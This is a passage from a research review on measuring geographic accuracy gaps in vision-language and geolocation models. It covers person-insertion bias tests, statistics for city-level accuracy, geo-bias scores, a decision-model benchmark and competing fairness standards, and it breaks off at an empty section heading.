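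Most comparisons with people are too small or too coarse to show how hard the images themselves are. *GeoAgent* tested six undergraduates from one Indian university, who named the right country in 36.6% of rounds and the right city in 7.1%. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 69.8% and 50.1%. Astruc and colleagues asked 80 people to each locate the same 50 images, and their guesses were off by 6,407 km on average, compared with 8,724 km for random guesses. Models find information in these pictures that ordinary people miss, so people's failure to locate a picture doesn't prove that it lacks clues.

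A breakdown by country is more useful. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data*, analysed 25 million guesses from an online game with about 740,000 users. A guess that is $d$ kilometres off earns

$$S = 5000\, e^{-d/s}$$

points, where $s$ is 1,805 km for games that cover the whole world. Players did well in Germany, France and Japan and poorly in the United States, China and Canada. Song and colleagues explain this by language, size and climate. Japanese signs identify a fairly small country, while the vegetation of a temperate roadside could be American, Canadian or Chinese.

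If image difficulty were the main cause of the models' gaps, the models should do poorly on the United States, but all four did best on it in the tests by Huang and colleagues. This is only moderate evidence against that explanation, because the game and those tests are scored differently. The game scores guesses by distance, so a player who recognises the United States but picks a spot 1,500 km away gets about 2,200 points, whereas a similar guess in a small country might be 300 km off and earn 4,200. Huang and colleagues scored the names of large cities, where the size of the country matters less.

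Human scores also depend on what people have learned. In Canada, the top 15% of players scored nearly ten times as much as the bottom 15%. The images evidently contain clues that take practice to notice, so a low average score may reflect unfamiliarity with a place as much as a lack of distinctive features.

*GeoAgent* sorted its 100 cities into five tiers by number of visitors, and well-visited cities tend to have recognisable sights. All six models had average errors 627 to 1,194 km larger in developing countries than in developed ones. Once the analysis accounted for the tiers, a country's level of development had no significant effect on the logarithm of the error or on city-level accuracy. This suggests that fame matters more than wealth, but visitor numbers reflect the amount of training data as well as distinctive sights. The logarithm also gives less weight to guesses on the wrong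 continent, which may account for much of the gap in average error.

### People as clues to place

A model may also judge a location by the people in the picture. If so, its answer should change when the person changes, even if the scene stays the same. The number of training examples for the place would not explain this change.

Niccoli and colleagues built GeoBiaset to test this. They took 329 geotagged photographs without people in the foreground, 47 from each of seven parts of the world, and used an image generator to make 28 versions of each by inserting an adult. The versions covered men and women from each of seven groups in FairFace, a dataset of faces labelled by apparent race, with clothing either left unspecified or typical of the group. Including the originals, the dataset has 9,541 images. All versions of a photograph have the same true location.

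The tests covered three systems built for geolocation (GeoCLIP, Img2Loc and G3) and four general vision-language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An answer within 2,500 km of the true location counted as identifying the right continent.

To see where the answers moved, Niccoli and colleagues linked each group to a list of countries, such as India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka for "Indian". They call these lists working definitions, not claims about where people belong. Their main new measure, POPI-Attack, is the share of answers that the inserted person pulls into the group's region. If $R_r$ is the region for group $r$, $\hat G_i$ the model's answer for photograph $i$ and $\hat G_i^r$ its answer after the edit, then

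$$\text{POPI-A}(r) = \frac{\#\{i : \hat G_i \notin R_r \text{ and } \hat G_i^r \in R_r\}}{\#\{i : \hat G_i \notin R_r\}}$$

POPI-Help is the share of initially wrong answers that move into the correct region, and POPI-Distraction is the share of initially correct answers that leave it. All figures in the table are percentages.

| System | Right continent, original | Right continent, edited | Relative fall | POPI-A | POPI-H | POPI-D |
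|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Img2Loc | 70.3 | 37.5 | 47 | 34.5 | 24.3 | 36.2 |
| G3 | 81.6 | 47.8 | 41 | 28.1 | 20.0 | 29.4 |
| GeoCLIP | 81.9 | 55.3 | 33 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 30.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 58.0 | 43.2 | 25 | 24.1 | 24.6 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 64.7 | 51.5 | 20 | 18.2 | 19.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 79.3 | 65.3 | 18 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 17.8 |
| GLM-4.1V | 82.8 | 69.2 | 16 | 16.2 | 14.8 | 16.4 |

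Every system became less accurate, and the specialised ones lost the most accuracy. Three larger general models, with 27 to 38 billion parameters, had relative falls of 16% to 22%. The abstract attributes the fall of 16% to 47% to inserting someone from a mismatched group, but these averages cover all the edited images, including those in which the person's group matches the region.

The published POPI values may not measure what the definitions describe. In every row, POPI-A equals six-sevenths of POPI-D plus one-seventh of POPI-H, to within rounding. The definitions do not require this, but it would be expected if POPI-H covered only photographs from the inserted person's own region, which are a seventh of the total, and POPI-D covered the rest.

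An inserted person also hides part of the scene, and the generator may alter the background. To separate these effects, Niccoli and colleagues blacked out the person in each edited image and put the same black shape on the original photograph. They also blurred the faces in the edited images. These comparisons split GeoCLIP's 26.6-point fall into four steps. The accuracy with a blurred face is calculated from the reported losses.

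| Image | Right continent (%) | Loss in points | Reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.9 | | |
| Original with black shape | 73.4 | 8.5 | Hidden scenery |
| Edited, person blacked out | 72.7 | 0.7 | Changed background |
| Edited, face blurred | 63.7 | 9.0 | Body, clothes and other non-facial cues |
| Edited, person fully visible | 55.3 | 8.4 | Face |

About two-thirds of the fall therefore comes from the visible person. Niccoli and colleagues treat this split as a diagnosis, not a formal causal analysis, and the split depends on the kind of mask. With a blurred shape instead of a black one, hidden scenery accounts for 5.2 points and the changed background for 5.8. But a blurred shape keeps some of the person's colours, so part of those 5.8 points may come from the person.

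The experiment has no control with a neutral object, such as a large suitcase, and any person facing the camera might distract a model. But general distraction wouldn't explain the differences between groups. For GeoCLIP, POPI-A was 37.1% for Black people and 16.5% for White people. Clothes typical of the group lowered GeoCLIP's accuracy by a further 15.5 points for Black people and 10.6 for East Asian people, but only 1.6 for White people. For some groups, inserting a person who matched the region raised accuracy.

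A landmark in the scene weakened the effect without removing it. GeoCLIP's POPI-D was 26.0% with a landmark and 33.2% without.

It is less clear how much this contributes to accuracy gaps between places. Most people in a photograph of Seoul look East Asian, so the clue will often help. It should do the most harm in cities with residents of many origins and in pictures of migrants and travellers. Niccoli and colleagues don't report the fall by region. The clue is unlikely to explain much of the gaps on Street View, where Google blurs faces and people are usually small, or on GeoDE's close-ups of objects.

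### What balanced data would change

Some of these causes probably result from skewed data. A rough clay surface is an unusual texture for a stove only because most training pictures show metal stoves. Richards and colleagues retrained a classifier's last layer on Dollar Street and showed that models can learn these differences from suitable examples. More pictures of Thailand and Vietnam should likewise help a model tell the two countries apart.

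Dark rooms and blocked views would remain a problem even with equal numbers of training examples. Training on more dark pictures might help somewhat, but it can't restore detail that the camera didn't record, so a gap would persist if poor homes have less light. Roadsides that could be in any of several countries would also remain hard to locate.

Captions written by people who know an object would teach models its name, but would solve only some naming problems. A test that accepts only "soap dispenser" as the label for a bar of soap would still mark the correct answer wrong.

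Models could rely on people's appearance almost as much even if their training data were balanced by country. With equal numbers of pictures from every country, most people in the Japanese pictures would still look East Asian, so appearance would still be a useful clue to location and training would still favor using it. Weakening that link would require training pictures in which people's appearance and location vary independently, much like the edited images in GeoBiaset.

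## How to measure a geographic accuracy gap

Two researchers can test the same model on the same photographs and report gaps of different sizes, because there are many ways to summarize right and wrong answers in one number. Chance can also produce large measured gaps between cities even when a model handles them equally well.

### Accuracy by city

Suppose a test covers $C$ cities and a model is right on $k_c$ of the $n_c$ images from city $c$. The accuracy for that city, $a_c$, and the macro average over all cities, $\bar a$, are

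$$a_c = \frac{k_c}{n_c}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} a_c$$

Overall accuracy mostly reflects the cities with the most images. The macro average counts each city equally, but it can still hide large gaps between them.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) collects formulas for summarising differences between groups. The table shows three of them, along with worst-group accuracy.

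| Measure | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | $\max_c a_c - \min_c a_c$ | Every city between the best and the worst |
| Ratio | $\max_c a_c \,/\, \min_c a_c$ | The level of accuracy, since 80% against 40% and 10% against 5% both give 2 |
| Variance | $\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_c (a_c-\bar a)^2$ | Which cities do badly |
| Worst-group accuracy | $\min_c a_c$ | How much better the model does elsewhere |

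Measuring the gap as a difference or as a ratio can change which model looks more biased. In the city tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o had a larger difference in accuracy than LLaVA between the "Western Europe and Others" group and Africa (26.8 points against 19.8), but LLaVA had the larger ratio (3.8 against 1.5).

### Distance errors and over-prediction

When a model answers with coordinates, researchers compute the distance $e_i$ in kilometres between each guess and the true location. Accuracy within $d$ kilometres is the share of the $n$ images with an error of at most $d$:

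$$A_d = \frac{\#\{i : e_i \le d\}}{n}, \qquad d = 1,\ 25,\ 200,\ 750 \text{ or } 2{,}500$$

Accuracy at a single threshold does not show how far off the misses are, and the size of a gap can depend heavily on the threshold, as it did in EarthWhere. The larger thresholds also match countries and continents only loosely. Madrid is about 700 km from Algiers, so a model that places a photograph of Algiers in Madrid is counted as correct at the 750 km threshold even though it names the wrong continent.

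The median distance error is the middle value when all the errors are sorted by size. It doesn't show how far off the worse half of the guesses are. A model that places 51% of images within a kilometre of their true location and the rest on the wrong continent has a median error below one kilometre. The mean takes every error into account, but a few huge ones can dominate it.

For over-prediction, a simple measure is the ratio

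$$O_c = \frac{\text{share of answers that name city } c}{\text{share of images from city } c}$$

A value above 1 means the model names the city too often. In Huang and colleagues' Depth set, the ratio was 4.4 for GPT-4o on Lagos and 6.0 for Gemini on São Paulo.

The ratio also equals the city's accuracy divided by the share of answers naming the city that are correct. A ratio of 1 therefore means only that these two figures are equal, and both could be 95% or 5%. The highest possible ratio depends on the city's share of the test images. It is 10 for a city with a tenth of the images and 2 for a city with half of them.

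### Gaps that arise by chance

A city's accuracy on a few images is a rough estimate of its accuracy on all the photographs one could take there. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true accuracy:

$$\frac{a + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95\% confidence}$$

For five correct answers out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 24% to 76%. The textbook formula for accuracy $a$ on $n$ images, $a \pm 1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, fails badly in small samples. If a model is right on all ten images, that formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

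*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated data with known accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and updates on the results.

Chance matters even more when someone compares the best and worst of many cities. Suppose a test has ten images from each of 60 cities, as in the Breadth set of Huang and colleagues, and a model's true accuracy is 44% in every city. The probability of getting $k$ images right in one city is

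$$P(k) = \binom{10}{k}\, 0.44^k\, 0.56^{10-k}$$

This gives each city a 2.4% chance of eight or more right answers and a 2.7% chance of one or none. Among 60 cities, one or two will probably score that high, and one or two that low. On average, the best city scores 80% and the worst 10%, a range of about 70 points even though the true gap is zero. With 100 images per city the range would still be about 23 points, and with 1,000 images about 7.

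Lum and colleagues found that all the summaries they examined, including the largest gap, the ratio and the variance, overstate the true differences between groups, especially when groups are small. For the variance, they derive the exact size of the error and a correction:

$$\text{corrected variance} = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_c (a_c-\bar a)^2 - \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \hat\sigma_c^2$$

Here $\hat\sigma_c^2$ is the variance that chance alone would produce in city $c$, estimated as $a_c(1-a_c)/n_c$. Without the correction, accuracy in the 60-city example would appear to vary typically by about 16 points between cities. The correction removes nearly all of that variation.

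Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by randomly resampling the data, doesn't solve the problem because it adds chance variation a second time. In a simulation with 100 groups of equal true accuracy, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the ordinary variance never contained the true value of zero. After Lum and colleagues corrected for both sources of chance, the intervals contained zero more than 99% of the time.

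Pooling cities into regions reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. The published percentages imply that Huang and colleagues had 90 images from the Western group and 120 from Africa. If each image counts as one observation, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's 26.8-point gap runs from about 15 to 39 points. For Gemini's 9.7-point gap, it runs from about −3 to 22, so Gemini may have had no gap.

### Repeated answers and related images

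Huang and colleagues ran each model three times per image, which gives 30 answers per city but still only ten images. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of chance. If a model answers each of $n$ questions $K$ times, the variance of its average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)$$

Repeating a question reduces only the part of the variance that comes from differences between a model's answers to the same question. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, three answers per question cut the variance by 44%, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than 67%. Counting three answers for each of 10 images as 30 independent images assumes that three answers per question already cut it by 67%.

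Images from the same city are also related, because a model that recognises the local street signs will often get several of them right. Miller recommends a clustered standard error for such cases:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j\ne i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s)}$$

$SE$ is the ordinary standard error, $s_{ic}$ is the score on image $i$ from city $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average score. The sum is large if the model's answers for images from the same city tend to be right or wrong together. If all ten images from each city had the same result, 120 images from 12 cities would provide only as much information as 12 independent observations. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *evalci* (2026) provides software for these calculations, which also handles repeated answers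 to the same item.

Whether to cluster by city depends on the claim. If the claim is only about the 12 African cities in a test, the uncertainty comes only from which images the researchers sampled in each city. If it is about African cities in general, there is also uncertainty from the choice of cities. Twelve cities is a small sample for this, and Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals are also unreliable when data are scarce.

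A multilevel model is a better option with many small cities. It estimates the accuracy of every city and the spread between cities together, and pulls each city's result towards the average $\mu$:

$$\hat a_c = w_c\, a_c + (1-w_c)\,\mu, \qquad w_c = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_c^2}$$

Here, $\sigma_0^2$ is the true variance between cities and $\sigma_c^2$ is the chance variance for city $c$. Pulling each city's estimate toward the average is called shrinkage. If the true accuracies have an average of 44% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate for a city with one right answer out of ten moves from 10% to 34%, and the estimate for a city with eight right answers out of ten moves from 80% to 54%. If the first city had scored 10% on 100 images, its estimate would move only to about 17%.

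*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) proves that shrinkage lowers the average squared error. In this example, the typical error falls from about 16 points to 8. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) notes that shrinkage also tends to reduce the number of differences that appear statistically significant, which guards against false alarms when someone compares every city with every other.

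However, shrinkage can hide unfair gaps in accuracy. It changes the results most for cities with the fewest images, and the model may really be failing in those cities. Pulling a small Nigerian city's result towards the average for other small Nigerian cities, instead of a world average, reduces this risk.

### Boundaries and weights

The size of a gap also depends on how researchers divide the map into regions. Suppose a model scores 80% in a country's two coastal cities and 40% in its two inland cities, and the north and south each have one coastal city and one inland city. Comparing north with south shows no gap, while comparing coast with interior shows a gap of 40 points. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem.

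*Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) illustrates the problem using 52 people on a map. A model gives a negative result to 54% of them overall, but to 90% in one small area. Boundaries that cut through this area can hide the cluster of negative results. Trying several ways of dividing the map helps, but researchers should choose them before seeing the results. Otherwise they may pick the division with the largest gap, which could be due to chance.

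Weights matter as much as boundaries. Take an invented region with three cities:

| City | Residents | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist city | 1 million | 800 | 80% |
| Port | 3 million | 150 | 50% |
| Industrial city | 16 million | 50 | 20% |

The region's accuracy is 72.5% if every image counts equally, 50% if every city does, and 27.5% if every resident does. The first figure measures accuracy on images like those in the test set, and the last comes closest to the experience of a typical resident. But the last is the least certain because 50 images account for 80% of its weight, giving it a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, compared with 3 for the first.

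### Geo-bias scores

A geo-bias score avoids fixed regions and measures how strongly a model's errors cluster in space. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *TorchSpatial*, based theirs on spatial self-information (SSI), which measures how unlikely a pattern on the map would be if its values were arranged at random:

$$\text{SSI} = -\log P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{random arrangement})$$

With natural logarithms, a pattern with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9, and one with a probability of one in a million scores 13.8. The calculation has five steps:

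1. Mark each test image as right or wrong, and collect the images around each wrong one within a set radius, such as 100 km.
2. Fill the area with evenly spaced background points that have a value of 0.
3. For the "unmarked" score, give every test image the value 1 and compute the SSI.
4. For the "marked" score, give right answers the value 1 and wrong answers −1, and compute the SSI again.
5. Average each score over all the areas.

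The unmarked score depends only on where the test images are located, while the marked score also depends on where the model is right or wrong. Wu and colleagues decided against Moran's I, an older measure of how similar neighbouring values are, because they think its values can't be compared between models.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoBS*, added scores based on relative entropy. They take an area $N$, divide it into patches $P_k$, and compare the mix of right and wrong answers in each patch with the mix in the whole area:

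$$\text{SRE}(N) = \sum_k \frac{\#P_k}{\#N}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h(N)\,\|\,h(P_k)\big)$$

$\#$ is the number of images and $h$ gives the shares of right and wrong answers. For an area with accuracy $a$ and a patch with accuracy $b$, the difference is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

Suppose a model is right on 70% of an area's images, with 90% accuracy in the western half and 50% in the eastern half. The Kullback–Leibler divergences between the overall accuracy and that of each half are 0.154 and 0.082, so the score, which is their average, is about 0.12. Splitting the same area into northern and southern halves with 70% accuracy each would give a score of zero. Wang and colleagues use squares, rings and sectors as patches to detect differences by scale, distance and direction.

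These scores don't show where the model does badly. A model that is equally poor everywhere in a large region can get a relative-entropy score of zero there, because every patch resembles its surroundings. Wang and colleagues also leave out areas where the model is always right or always wrong, because the formula can become infinite there. By default they weight areas by number of images, though they note that users could choose land area, population or GDP instead.

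### Why raw scores depend on accuracy

If a model gets almost everything wrong, the marked SSI score is high regardless of where the few right answers fall, because nearly every test image has the value −1 and stands out from the background zeros. The same happens if nearly everything is right. The main text of *TorchSpatial* describes the marked score as a difference from the score for randomly placed errors, which would correct this, but the step-by-step procedure in its appendix doesn't include that subtraction.

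Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, apply a shuffle correction. They compute a score $S$ for the real results, then randomly reassign the right and wrong marks among the same locations and subtract the new score:

$$S_\Delta = S(\text{real marks}) - S(\text{shuffled marks})$$

The corrected SSI score averages zero if errors fall at random, whatever the model's accuracy. One tested system used only coordinates to guess what everyday photographs showed, and was right 12.1% of the time. Its SSI score was 327 before the correction and 9.4 after.

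The correction also changes an earlier finding by Wu and colleagues, who reported that classifiers with access to coordinates were more accurate but had much higher geo-bias scores. On iNat2018, a set of species photographs, Wongso and colleagues found that adding location raised a classifier's raw geo-bias score from 30.1 to 69.8, but its corrected score only from 23.3 to 28.4. Most of the apparent increase was therefore unrelated to where the errors occurred.

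Shuffling sets the zero point of the scale, but equally strong clustering could still give different scores at different accuracies. Shuffling also can't distinguish poor accuracy in certain places from poor accuracy on subjects, such as beaches, that cluster geographically.

### Results from GeoDecisions

Wongso and colleagues developed the correction for GeoDecisions, a benchmark for decision models, which assign a probability to each label on a list instead of writing an answer. The team tested four models that anyone can download (pplx-decider-v1.2, GLiDE-27B, KnowLine-31B-Gen1 and Sieve-31B-v3) and two commercial ones (OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and TypeSafe's Jev-1.14).

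The first task is image recognition on everyday photographs, satellite images and two sets of species photographs. The table compares the corrected SSI scores of the four downloadable models with those of ordinary classifiers trained on each dataset. It leaves out the commercial models because Wongso and colleagues ran them on only 2,000 images per dataset, too few to give comparable scores. The "location prior" is a separate program that estimates how likely each label is at given coordinates.

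| Images | Classifier | Decision models | Classifier with location prior | Decision models with location prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 5.9 | 19.5–28.2 | 5.2 | 21.6–26.6 |
| Satellite images | 333 | 354–370 | 331 | 354–373 |
| Species, iNat2017 | 40.1 | 16.2–30.3 | 53.9 | 12.5–17.2 |
| Species, iNat2018 | 23.3 | 34.2–53.9 | 28.4 | 6.3–7.3 |

On everyday photographs, the decision models were more accurate than the classifier (63–64% versus 50%), but their errors were three to five times as clustered by this score. Wongso and colleagues suggest that uneven web data may be the reason, but they didn't test this. Most of these photographs come from the United States, so the result is weak evidence about gaps between continents. On iNat2017, the decision models' errors were less clustered than the classifier's, so decision models are not always more biased.

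The location prior works by multiplying two probabilities:

$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{image, location}) \propto f(\text{label} \mid \text{image}) \times g(\text{label} \mid \text{location})$$

The prior makes a bird that lives only in South America a less likely answer for a photograph from Kenya. It raised the downloadable models' accuracy by 4 to 6 points on satellite images, 13 to 14 on iNat2017 and 25 to 27 on iNat2018, but didn't help on everyday photographs. Clustering fell sharply on iNat2018 and changed little on satellite images. Writing the coordinates into the prompt raised accuracy by only 5 to 7 points on species photographs and barely changed it elsewhere. The prior needs the location of each image and labelled training data from the same collection, so it isn't a general remedy.

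The order of the labels was another source of random variation. When Wongso and colleagues shuffled the labels three times, the downloadable models gave the same answer every time for only 66% to 80% of images. Overall accuracy barely changed because gains and losses cancelled out across 2,000 images, but they may not cancel out in a city with only ten images.

In the second task, the models rated residents of 2,000 places on five traits, using only a text description of each place. The bias score multiplies three quantities: the correlation between a model's ratings and infant mortality (a stand-in for poverty), the average spread of the ratings, and the square of the share of questions the model answered. A negative score means lower ratings for poorer places.

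| Trait | KnowLine-31B-Gen1 | Sieve-31B-v3 | Jev-1.14 | pplx-decider-v1.2 | GLiDE-27B | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | −0.84 | −0.68 | −0.64 | −0.51 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| Work ethic | −0.79 | −0.47 | −0.28 | −0.37 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| Morality | −0.41 | −0.26 | −0.18 | −0.32 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Likability | −0.23 | −0.30 | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| Attractiveness | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.01 |

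All six models rated poorer places lower on every trait. The language models behind the downloadable models mostly had similar scores, so much of the bias was present before they were converted into decision models. A score that multiplies several quantities can be close to zero because just one of them is small. GPT-6 Luna looks almost unbiased on intelligence because it rated nearly every place about 5 out of 10, but in a sample of 500 places, the small differences between its ratings still had a correlation of about −0.5 to −0.6 with infant mortality.

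### Linking a gap to frequency

A well-measured gap can still have many causes. To test whether pre-training frequency is one of them, researchers first need images from each place that are matched by type of camera, type of scene and distance from the city centre. Otherwise, they can mistake a difference between photographs for a difference between cities. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy on Shanghai rose by 57 points with a different set of pictures.

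They can then account for the remaining differences with covariates, which are other measured features that may affect accuracy:

$$\log\frac{P_{ic}}{1-P_{ic}} = \alpha + \beta\log_{10}(1+f_c) + \gamma^{\top}x_{ic} + u_c$$

$P_{ic}$ is the probability of a correct answer on image $i$ from city $c$, and $f_c$ is the number of training captions about the city. The covariates $x_{ic}$ include lighting, income and population, and $u_c$ is the effect of anything else that makes the city easy or hard for the model. A positive $\beta$ means that accuracy rises with frequency among otherwise similar images and cities.

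Frequency differs only between cities, so a test with 60 cities offers just 60 data points for estimating $\beta$, however many images it has. A multilevel model still needs covariates. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that shrinkage alone does not address confounding, the influence of unmeasured factors on both frequency and accuracy. The model's confidence should not be a covariate, because frequency may raise accuracy partly by making the model more certain.

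The last control is a baseline without the image, like the program that always answers "Seoul" for KoreaGEO. A model's score means little without the baseline's score to subtract from it. Such baselines are rare. *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?* (Tan, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that predict features of buildings from street photographs, and none compared its model with a prediction from location or neighbouring buildings alone.

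### Seeing the street or knowing the place

Tan tested three small models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash) on seven features of streets, buildings and neighbourhoods. Where the data allowed, each model answered from the image alone, from context such as the city name or coordinates, and from both. The table compares the image-only results with the best prediction made without the image, such as one from nearby buildings or a public register.

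| Feature | Measure | Without image | Image only, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Balanced accuracy (%) | 72.3 | 50.4–54.7 |
| Kerb ramps | Accuracy (%) | 78.0 | 52.7–76.0 |
| Building type | Accuracy (%) | 58.8 | 72.2–77.3 |
| Building function | Accuracy (%) | 56.0 | 59.0–63.0 |
| Number of floors, buildings with 1–4 | Within one floor (%) | 59.3 | 86.0–92.0 |
| Population | Average error on a ten-point scale | 1.78 | 2.03–2.65 |

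Images were most useful for features that a photograph clearly shows. For house prices, the seventh feature, nearby areas gave far better predictions than images, but mainly because many neighbouring areas had the same recorded price.

Tan then swapped each image for one from another place and left the context unchanged. Accuracy fell by 59 to 67 points for building type and 35 to 46 for the number of floors, so the models were using the images for these tasks. For population, the new images came from a different city, but two of the three models stayed about as accurate. Since the prompt still named the original city, these two models relied on the name. The result doesn't show whether they could recognise the city from a picture, although Tan concludes that they appeared to recognise the place rather than interpret the scene.

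Covariates can help explain differences within a single city. In the floor-count data, the advantage of images over data from nearby buildings grew by 5.7 points each time the distance to the nearest building with a known floor count doubled (95% interval 1.4 to 10.0), after accounting for metropolitan area, building height, distance from the camera and the year of the image. Images can therefore be more useful in parts of a city where the surroundings are less well mapped.

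Tan didn't compare accuracy between world regions, but the same conditions would work for that comparison. If a model names Paris more often than Kano even without an image, part of the accuracy gap comes from a bias toward answering Paris. If adding the image raises accuracy more for Paris than for Kano, the model also extracts more information from pictures of Paris.

Test labels can introduce a similar problem. In OpenFACADES, a public dataset of buildings, a model labeled each photograph but was also given the floor count from OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers. For buildings with 16 or more floors, 97% of these labels fell in the correct height range according to the map, compared with 47% of answers from images alone. The model had probably copied many of the recorded values. If such labels are used to test other models, measured differences in accuracy between cities will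 partly reflect how well volunteers have mapped each city.

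## What to report, and what fairness requires

Who is worse off because of an accuracy gap depends on the task. In recognition, people in low-accuracy places are worse off, because any product that uses the model works less well for them. In geolocation, people in high-accuracy places can be worse off, because strangers can find them more easily from their photographs.

### Which way the unfairness runs

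In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o was much less accurate on African cities than on Western ones. This disadvantages African cities if an aid agency uses the model to sort photographs of flood damage. But it helps someone there who is hiding from a violent former partner.

Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models on four collections of photographs. A guess counted as correct if it fell within 1 km of the true location, or within 100 km for street views. The averages in the last column are calculated from the reported scores.

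| Photographs | Distance allowed | Best model, GPT-4.1 (%) | Average of 25 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembling social media posts | 1 km | 61.0 | 34.8 |
| Flickr, small set | 1 km | 23.2 | 12.5 |
| Flickr, large set | 1 km | 19.1 | 9.3 |
| Street views | 100 km | 11.6 | 3.5 |

The 61% in the paper's abstract is therefore the best model's score, not a typical one. All 25 scores on these photographs are whole numbers, which suggests that the team used only about 100 of the collection's 1,000 images. With 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for that 61% runs from 51% to 70%.

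Chance can't explain the difference between the first and last rows, but the choice of photographs may explain part of it. About 85% of the images resembling social media posts contain text, and about half come from the United States. The street views come from all over the world and include rural areas. The low scores on street views may also be out of date, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on the street photographs that Li and colleagues used.

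Grainge and colleagues conclude that models are better at locating people's surroundings than at locating the plainer scenes that matter in disaster response. They report no results by city or region, so it is unclear where residents are most exposed.

Some models refused to answer, which protects the people in the photographs but makes the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's o4-mini gave no usable location for 61.4% of images, largely because it refused. Its country accuracy was still 72.0%, so that score can't count all of these failures as errors.

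Leaving refusals out of accuracy can hide a gap between places. Suppose a model answers for all 100 photographs from one city and gets 70 right, but refuses 50 of 100 from another city and gets 35 right. Its accuracy is 70% in both cities if refusals are excluded, but 70% and 35% if they count as errors. Residents of the second city get half as much help from the model and are half as easy to find from a photograph.

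Over-prediction also affects who is at risk. Most of GPT-4o's "Lagos" answers for Nigerian photographs were wrong, so a stalker who trusted one would usually search the wrong city. This protects the person in the photograph but could lead the stalker to a stranger in Lagos who looks similar.

### Three standards that can conflict

Fairness between places could mean at least three things. In the table, $a_c$ is a model's accuracy in city $c$, $t$ is a chosen threshold, $r_c$ is how often someone tries to locate a resident against their will, and $h_c$ is the harm if the attempt succeeds.

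| Standard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | $a_c$ is the same in every city |
| Minimum level | $a_c \ge t$ in every city |
| Equal exposure to harm | $r_c \, a_c \, h_c$ is the same in every city |

Choosing the model with the smallest accuracy gap between regions can mean choosing a worse model. In Huang and colleagues' tests, LLaVA had a smaller gap than GPT-4o between Western and African cities, but it was right on only 7.2% of the African images. An aid agency would be better off with GPT-4o in both groups of cities. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. A gap can close because the better-off lose, without anyone gaining, and this largely happened on GeoDE with the small model that Wang and colleagues trained on 100 billion pairs.

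A minimum level avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the threshold, and gaps above it do not count. A model with 99% accuracy in Oslo and 70% in Ouagadougou would meet a minimum of 70%.

In geolocation, the best model can be different under each of the three standards. Suppose a developer can release one of three versions. Being found does four times as much harm in city B as in city A, because city B's government jails its critics. Attempts to find people are equally common in both cities.

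| Version | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Relative harm in A | Relative harm in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60 | 240 |
| 2 | 90% | 65% | 90 | 260 |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 80 | 80 |

Version 1 is the best choice if fairness requires equal accuracy, version 2 if it requires at least 65% accuracy, and version 3 if it requires equal exposure. Version 2 gives an aid agency the best results in both cities, but it makes residents of both easiest to find.

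A standard of equal exposure also allows levelling down, because a model that puts everyone in equal and serious danger would meet it. An upper limit on harm makes more sense, but it would still be hard to apply because reliable figures for $r_c$ and $h_c$ would be very difficult to collect.

For recognition, the best standard seems to be a minimum accuracy for every region and a published gap between regions, since higher accuracy mostly helps people. For geolocation, the right standard depends on who uses the model. A tool for aid agencies should reach a minimum accuracy everywhere, while a public chatbot needs limits on locating private individuals. Those limits should depend on what the photograph shows, such as a private home, rather than the country it was taken in, because a chatbot that refused only photographs from one country would reveal the country by refusing.

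### What developers publish about accuracy

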